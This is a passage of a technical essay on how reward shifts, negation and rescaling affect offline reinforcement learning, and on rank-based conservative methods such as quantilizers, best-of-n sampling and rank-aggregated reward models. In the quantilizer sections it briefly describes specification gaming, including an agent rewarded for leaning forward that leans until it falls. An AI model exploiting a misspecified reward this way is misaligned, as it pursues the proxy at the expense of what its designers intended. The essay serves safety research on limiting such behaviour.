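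Dividing Q-values by their average absolute value doesn't cancel a constant shift in the rewards. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 12, so the divisor is 11 and the normalized gap is 2/11, or 0.18. Suppose also that the worse action is the recorded one, and the better action is at a squared distance of 0.2 from it. With a weight of 2.5 on the normalized Q-values, the better action has an advantage of 2.5 × 0.18 = 0.45, which outweighs the imitation penalty of 0.2. With a discount of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises the Q-values to 110 and 112. The normalized gap falls to 2/111, or 0.018, and the advantage falls to 0.045, so the policy imitates the recorded action. Subtracting 0.11 from every original reward instead moves the Q-values to −1 and 1. The divisor becomes 1 and the normalized gap becomes 2, so the imitation term has little effect.

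Fujimoto and Gu found that α values of 2 and 3 performed almost the same, but 1 and 4 did worse on some tasks. The shift of 1 in this example has the same effect as lowering α to 0.25, well below all of these values. Dividing by the average distance of Q from its mean would remove the problem. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the original divisor by default, so it depends on the zero point in the same way. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the strength of such constraints crucial and looks for a way to set it without tuning on each dataset.

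### Shifts that act through initial values

A shift can also change what an agent learns even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that a positive shift makes learning more conservative and a negative one makes it more exploratory.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which actions the policy prefers, because a new Q-network outputs values near zero. With a discount γ of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises all the true Q-values by 100. Training pulls the network's estimates for recorded actions up toward the new values, while its estimates for actions outside the data stay closer to zero. If a recorded action is worth −5 and the network values an unrecorded one at 0, the policy prefers the unrecorded action. After the shift, the recorded action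 is worth 95, so the policy prefers it instead. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes all the recorded actions look worse than the unrecorded ones. In general, adding b to every reward is like leaving the rewards unchanged and starting the network's outputs at −b/(1 − γ).

This caution depends on how the network generalizes. Much of it disappears if training on recorded actions also raises the value estimates for unrecorded ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge assuming that some unfamiliar actions keep values near zero.

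Sun and colleagues tested reward shifts on datasets of 10,000 transitions, with ten runs per setting. BCQ, a method that restricts the policy to actions like the recorded ones, got worse during training as it overfitted. Adding 8, 20 or 50 to every reward improved its performance in each case. With conservative Q-learning, the best constant depended on the dataset. On a medium-quality Hopper dataset, adding 1 worked better than adding 8, and larger constants hurt performance. On a similar dataset for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, adding 50 worked better than adding 8. Negative shifts made offline learning worse. Sun and colleagues say there is no theory yet for choosing the constant.

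A larger reward for survival could also explain at least some of these gains. Falling ends the episode in both Hopper and Walker2d, so adding 8 to Hopper's rewards raises the reward for staying upright from 1 to 9 per step. Sun and colleagues' formula for the change in Q, b/(1 − γ), omits this effect because it assumes that episodes never end. A test on HalfCheetah, where episodes always last 1,000 steps, would separate the two explanations.

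Sun and colleagues' online experiments support the explanation based on initial values. A popular exploration method gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar states. When they added this bonus to a standard Q-learning agent on five exploration tasks, the agent did worse than it did without the bonus, apparently because the bonus was positive and acted like a positive shift. The bonus helped after they shifted it below zero.

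By the same reasoning, subtracting 1 on AntMaze should make an offline agent less conservative, because the network's initial estimates are at the top of the range of true values. The subtraction also makes differences between returns 100 times larger, so its overall effect on a given method is hard to predict from either change alone.

### Good behavior from the wrong reward

Li and colleagues went further and replaced the reward altogether. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, giving some the true reward and others a reward of zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They then scored every agent on the true reward, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. The table gives results for ATAC, an algorithm that trains the policy against an adversary that looks for pessimistic values consistent with the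 data:

| Dataset | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixture of many policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert policies | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, an agent rewarded for going backward and falling over learned to hop forward better than an agent given the correct reward. The first agent stayed upright for 998 steps on average, compared with 457 in the data.

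Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a "survival instinct" in the agent and data that favor good behavior. A sufficiently pessimistic agent treats leaving the data as a terrible outcome, so it plans to stay where it has data for as long as possible, and the reward only affects how it does so. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the longest recordings are mostly of robots that hop well. An imitator copies each recorded action, including those that lead to a fall a few steps later. A pessimistic planner avoids those actions because the recordings end when the robot falls.

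The failures fit this account. HalfCheetah recordings all have the same length, so staying within the data is a weak sign of quality, and agents trained on the wrong rewards did much worse. With data from the mixture of policies, an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor, so the reward matters more there too.

Two details of the setup make the result less surprising. When training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. If they had kept them, falling would have been familiar from the data, and attractive under the negated reward because it ends the penalty for staying upright. They also chose each algorithm's settings separately for every dataset and reward, using scores on the true reward, so the true reward influenced the result. Deleting the falls doesn't explain ATAC's success, since ATAC scored 88.1 on the first dataset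 with the falls deleted and the true reward. But it seems to explain some failures of conservative Q-learning (CQL). On the Walker2d dataset in the table, CQL scored 14.5 with the negated reward. With the true reward, it scored 81.4 on the original data but only 2.1 after the falls were deleted.

The effect also appeared on Meta-World, where negating the rewards should have worked against it. Negation makes the reward positive at every step, so a robot arm gets the most reward by never finishing its task. ATAC still succeeded 81% of the time on a reaching task, compared with 86% with the true reward and 59% for imitation. Successful recordings end with a marker that the agent can treat as staying at the goal forever, while failed ones stop after 500 steps, with no data on what happens next.

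There is little more recent evidence. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) replaced the rewards on 30% of the transitions in its source dataset with random numbers between −1 and 1, found little change in performance, and suggested the survival instinct as a possible reason. This is a much weaker test than negation because the other 70% of transitions kept their correct rewards, so a network could have averaged out the noise.

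### Why ignoring the sign is not invariance

The agent's behavior barely changes whatever happens to the reward, but this isn't a stronger form of the invariance that utility theory asks for. That invariance covers only positive affine transformations, and negation isn't one. Even an agent that always did nothing would behave identically under the true, zero and negated rewards. When an offline agent does so, it is following its data and its pessimism, much like the earlier rule whose uncertainty penalty was large enough to decide every choice.

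The agent's indifference to the reward depends on the reward's scale. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes rewards between −1 and 1 and requires enough pessimism to outweigh them. Take MOReL with an X of 1, so that the unknown is worth about −100. If rewards run from 0 to 1, every known path is still worth at least −100 after negation, so the agent has no reason to leave the data. If they run from 0 to 10, a known path can fall to −1,000 after negation, and the agent then prefers the unknown.

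A useful check would be to train the same method on r, 2r + 3 and −r, with fixed settings and episodes of equal length. The first two should give the same policy and the third a different one. Li and colleagues recommend a comparison similar to the one with −r, in which an offline method is evaluated by training it on wrong rewards as well as the true one. By that standard, ATAC's drop from 91.5 to 41.0 on HalfCheetah is good evidence that it can use a reward, but its score on the first Hopper dataset is not.

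An agent that a sign error can't easily turn against its users has some safety value. A developer can also use the effect deliberately by deleting dangerous behavior from the data. Li and colleagues removed every transition with a safety cost from 16 benchmark datasets and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of them, while the best specialized safety method on each task did so on 7. On the tasks that involved moving in a circle, however, ATAC's cost was several times the limit.

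The drawback is that correcting the reward may not correct the behavior. Li and colleagues warn that if the data contain a social bias, relabeling them with a better reward may not remove it. Yu and colleagues' experiments show how much keeping a policy close to the data can limit its performance. They relabeled recordings of HalfCheetah running with a reward for jumping while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. Three methods that keep the policy close to the recorded actions reached at most 1,070, while MOPO, whose penalty allows some departures from the data, reached 4,017.

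## Quantilizers and other choices by rank

Most conservative objectives combine a reward with another term, such as a penalty or a distance from recorded actions, so the units of the two have to match. A rule that uses only the ranking of actions by reward avoids this problem, because shifting the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the ranking.

The best-known rule of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It needs a base distribution D over actions that people already trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility U and samples from the top fraction q of D:

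Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions in the top fraction q, and 0 for all others

An action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates D. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose only the best action that D ever takes.

If h is any strictly increasing function, such as a positive affine transformation, then h(U(a)) is greater than h(U(b)) exactly when U(a) is greater than U(b). Replacing U with h(U) therefore preserves the ranking. D and q don't depend on U, so Q doesn't change either.

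Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses among ten equally likely actions with whole-number utilities from 1 to 10. It takes each of the two best actions half the time. Multiplying every utility by 100 and subtracting 400 changes the top two utilities to 500 and 600, while cubing the original utilities changes them to 729 and 1,000. Neither change affects the ranking, so the quantilizer still takes the same two actions. Negation reverses the ranking, so the quantilizer takes the two actions that were originally worst.

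The proof covers increasing transformations of the numbers that the quantilizer ranks. If someone transforms the utilities of uncertain outcomes before averaging them, only positive affine transformations are safe. For example, a coin flip between 0 and 10 averages 5, which beats a certain 4, but if we take square roots first, the flip averages 1.58 and the certain option is worth 2. A reward model that scores each response directly involves no averaging, so any increasing transformation of its scores is harmless, even a different one for each prompt.

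### The cost bound

Suppose actions can have harmful effects that U leaves out, with an expected cost c(a) that is never negative. No action's probability under Q exceeds D(a)/q, so:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = E_D[c]/q

The expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. The derivation doesn't use U, so the bound holds whatever U's scale, and even if U has the wrong sign. In the example, a sign error raises the probability of each of the two worst actions from 10% to 50%, while a maximizer with the same error would take the worst action every time.

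The bound also covers rare disasters, which a limit on KL divergence does not. The quantilizer's KL divergence from D is log(1/q), or 1.61 nats when q is 0.2. If D takes an action once in a million times, this quantilizer takes it at most five times in a million. A policy limited to the same divergence can take it almost 15% of the time if the action's score is high enough.

Among all strategies that satisfy this bound for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. A strategy that assigned a probability above D(a)/q to any action a would break the bound if all the cost fell on that action. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility within this limit by giving the top-ranked actions the full D(a)/q.

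The guarantee depends on the assumption that hidden effects are never good. Carey (2019) shows in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that it weakens as the largest possible hidden benefit grows, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average. In the example, suppose the eight lowest-ranked actions each have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the top two each have a hidden harm of 4,000. The average over D is zero, but the quantilizer loses 4,000 every time, which is the largest average loss possible when the average over D is zero and benefits are capped at 1,000. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee.

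Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the agent's reward differed from the one used to judge it. In a version of Hopper, for example, the agent earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Carey's quantilizers, which imitated only the top-ranked human demonstrations, did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on Hopper, with q at 0.01, but did somewhat worse than it on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

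### What a ranking leaves out

The drawback of using only ranks is that the size of a gain can't affect the choice. If the best action in the example were worth 1,000 instead of 10, the quantilizer would still choose that action only half the time. If all ten utilities were within 0.001 of each other, it would still avoid eight of the actions, and might incur five times the base distribution's cost for almost no gain.

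A designer could adjust q to the stakes, but this brings the unit back. Let k be the base distribution's expected hidden cost, in the same unit as U. When hidden effects are only harmful, the quantilizer's guaranteed performance is E_Q[U] − k/q. With k at 0.5, the example gives:

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 5.00 | 7.00 | 7.33 | 7.25 | 0.3 |
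| After adding 10 | 15.00 | 17.00 | 17.33 | 17.25 | 0.3 |
| After doubling | 15.00 | 16.50 | 16.33 | 15.75 | 0.2 |
| After doubling, k doubled too | 10.00 | 14.00 | 14.67 | 14.50 | 0.3 |

The quantilizer is invariant for a fixed q, but the best q stays the same after a rescaling only if someone resets k.

Another possible change is to sample from all actions whose utility is within 10% of the highest. This rule accounts for the size of the gaps, but it depends on the zero point. In the example, it allows the actions worth 9 and 10. Adding 90 to every utility makes it allow all ten.

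The rule doesn't respond to uncertainty about U either. If a quantilizer ranks responses by an ensemble's mean score, a response scored 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 ranks the same as one that all five models score at 3. The protection comes entirely from D, and it weakens over many decisions. Quantilizing two decisions separately with q at 1/8 can make a pair of actions 64 times as likely as under D, while quantilizing the pair as a single plan limits the factor to 8. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. This compounding is a reason to rank a language model's whole responses instead of individual tokens, since quantilizing 100 tokens in turn with q at 0.5 allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

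A quantilizer is also poorly suited to tasks that people almost never accomplish. If D assigns a probability of one in a billion to a plan that cures a disease, the quantilizer will find that plan reliably only if q is about one in a billion, which makes the cost bound too loose to be useful.

### Best-of-n sampling and training on ranks

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, is similar to a quantilizer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe each response by u, the fraction of the base model's responses that score below it. The selected response's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n. Best-of-n therefore depends only on ranks, and it has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Under the same bound, the quantilizer's choices rank higher on average. With a bound of 5, they average the 90th percentile, while best-of-5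 averages the 83rd.

This invariance applies to whatever score the method ranks. If that score is already a reward minus a penalty, ranking happens after the subtraction and cannot correct a mismatch between their units. GRPO's normalization has the same limitation.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a penalized score of this kind. From the reward they subtract a measure of how unusual a response is, computed with a network trained on typical responses, after scaling both to a variance of 1. On grade-school mathematics problems with 512 samples each, accuracy rose from 71.2% with the reward alone to 81.0% with the best mixture, and the penalty alone gave 79.8%. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning problems, the penalty alone scored 22.1%, the combination 11.0% and the reward alone 1.7%. Scaling the two terms to the same variance therefore doesn't determine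 how much weight the reward should get.

Ranks can also replace rewards during training. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace each reward with the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, then train with the usual KL penalty. The new reward always runs from 0 to 1, so the KL coefficient β needs no resetting when the reward model's scores change. β also acquires a meaning much like that of q. If there are many possible responses and no ties, the best policy's density at quantile u is proportional to e^(u/β), and its highest value is:

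1 / (β·(1 − e^(−1/β)))

With β at 0.1, no response becomes more than about 10 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected hidden cost rises by at most that factor.

### Setting the caution parameter

A quantilizer and the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter each have one caution parameter between 0 and 1. A quantilizer becomes a maximizer when its parameter, q, is tiny and an imitator when q is 1. The pessimistic agent considers a set of world-models, and its parameter, β (unrelated to the KL coefficient), sets how much of the agent's probability that set must cover. With a low β the agent trusts its most likely world-model, while Cohen acknowledges that a β high enough to be confidently safe may make it defer to its mentor every time. Good settings presumably lie in between, but finding them seems to require knowing the true utility, and the designer doesn't.

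Suppose the top 0.1% of actions by score are all disasters in one possible world and the only useful actions in another. With q at 0.001, every choice comes from this group. With q at 0.2, only one choice in 200 does, which makes disasters rare in the first world but also makes useful choices rare in the second. No setting of q suits a designer who can't tell the two worlds apart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q will seem to improve performance "until (possibly sudden) failure".

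The parameter q is easier to interpret than β. If people cause a certain accident in one decision out of a million, and a developer will tolerate one in 10,000, q must be at least 0.01. The comparable bound for β depends on the initial probability of a particular world-model, which nobody is likely to know. The right amount of pessimism can also vary with the situation. An agent that finds an unlabeled button connected to nuclear missiles would be wise to leave it alone if the button launches them, but doing so would be disastrous if the button cancels a launch.

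Developers who can check some answers can measure how quality changes toward the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues use half of the checked data to test whether the top-ranked responses are worse than average. If they are, the same half is used to choose a cap on n, the number of samples per prompt, and the other half to test that cap. Applying an increasing transformation to the scores doesn't change the result. In public data covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, top-ranked responses were rarely worse than average, and every case involved writing code. But a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of responses has almost no effect until n is around 1/δ, so good results with 32 samples per prompt are little evidence that results will be good with 10,000.

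The amount of preference data offers another guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most:

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The bound stops rising once K passes the logarithm, so they recommend that K grow in proportion to log(pM). The reward's unit affects σ but not this recommendation. For a quantilizer, K is log(1/q), so 1/q should grow as a power of pM. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. However, the formula concerns average reward, so a developer could not use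 it to work out how to avoid a rare disaster.

### Combining ranks from several reward models

Rank-based rules can also account for disagreement between models, for example by valuing a response at a fixed quantile of its ensemble scores, such as the second lowest of five. *Quantile Maximization* gives axioms for choosing by quantiles, a family of rules that runs from maxmin to maxmax. If response A scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and B scores 1.75 four times and 0.5 once, maxmin chooses B and the second-lowest rule chooses A. Applying one increasing function to every score changes neither choice. Adding a different constant to each model's scores can still change both, because the rules compare scores from different models.

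Ranking the responses within each model before combining the models removes that problem. In the Borda count, each model gives a response one point for every response it ranks lower, and a response's score is its total across models. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) recommend such rules for combining the goals of several people, because doubling one person's reward can change which policy has the highest total but can't change anyone's ranking.

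The Borda count passes the strictest of Sen's comparability conditions, under which the members share neither a zero point nor a unit. By Arrow's theorem, it must then violate another condition, which is independence of irrelevant alternatives:

| Third response | Model 1's order | Model 2's order | Points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, C, B | B, A, C | A 3, B 2, C 1 | A |
| D | A, B, D | B, D, A | A 2, B 3, D 1 | B |

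In both rows, model 1 ranks A above B and model 2 ranks B above A, but replacing one losing response with another changes the winner. The same happens in this example when responses are scored by their worst rank instead of their total.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and finds the same conflict between the conditions. Choosing only a winner, as best-of-n does, doesn't avoid the conflict, since *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a similar theorem for that case. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such results as warnings that don't directly determine what to do with learned rewards. Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule must work for every possible set of rankings, while reward models trained for the same task mostly agree.

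A fixed comparison group makes the violation less troublesome. Each model can score a response by the fraction of stored reference responses it ranks below that response, as *InfAlign* does with a single model. The choice between A and B then still depends on the stored set, but not on which other candidates the optimizer samples. Taking the lowest fraction across models makes the rule cautious about disagreement, and applying a different increasing transformation to each model's reward still leaves the result unchanged. However, the rule can't recover how far apart a model's rewards are. A response that one model ranks below the entire stored set scores 0, whether its reward is slightly or far below the others.
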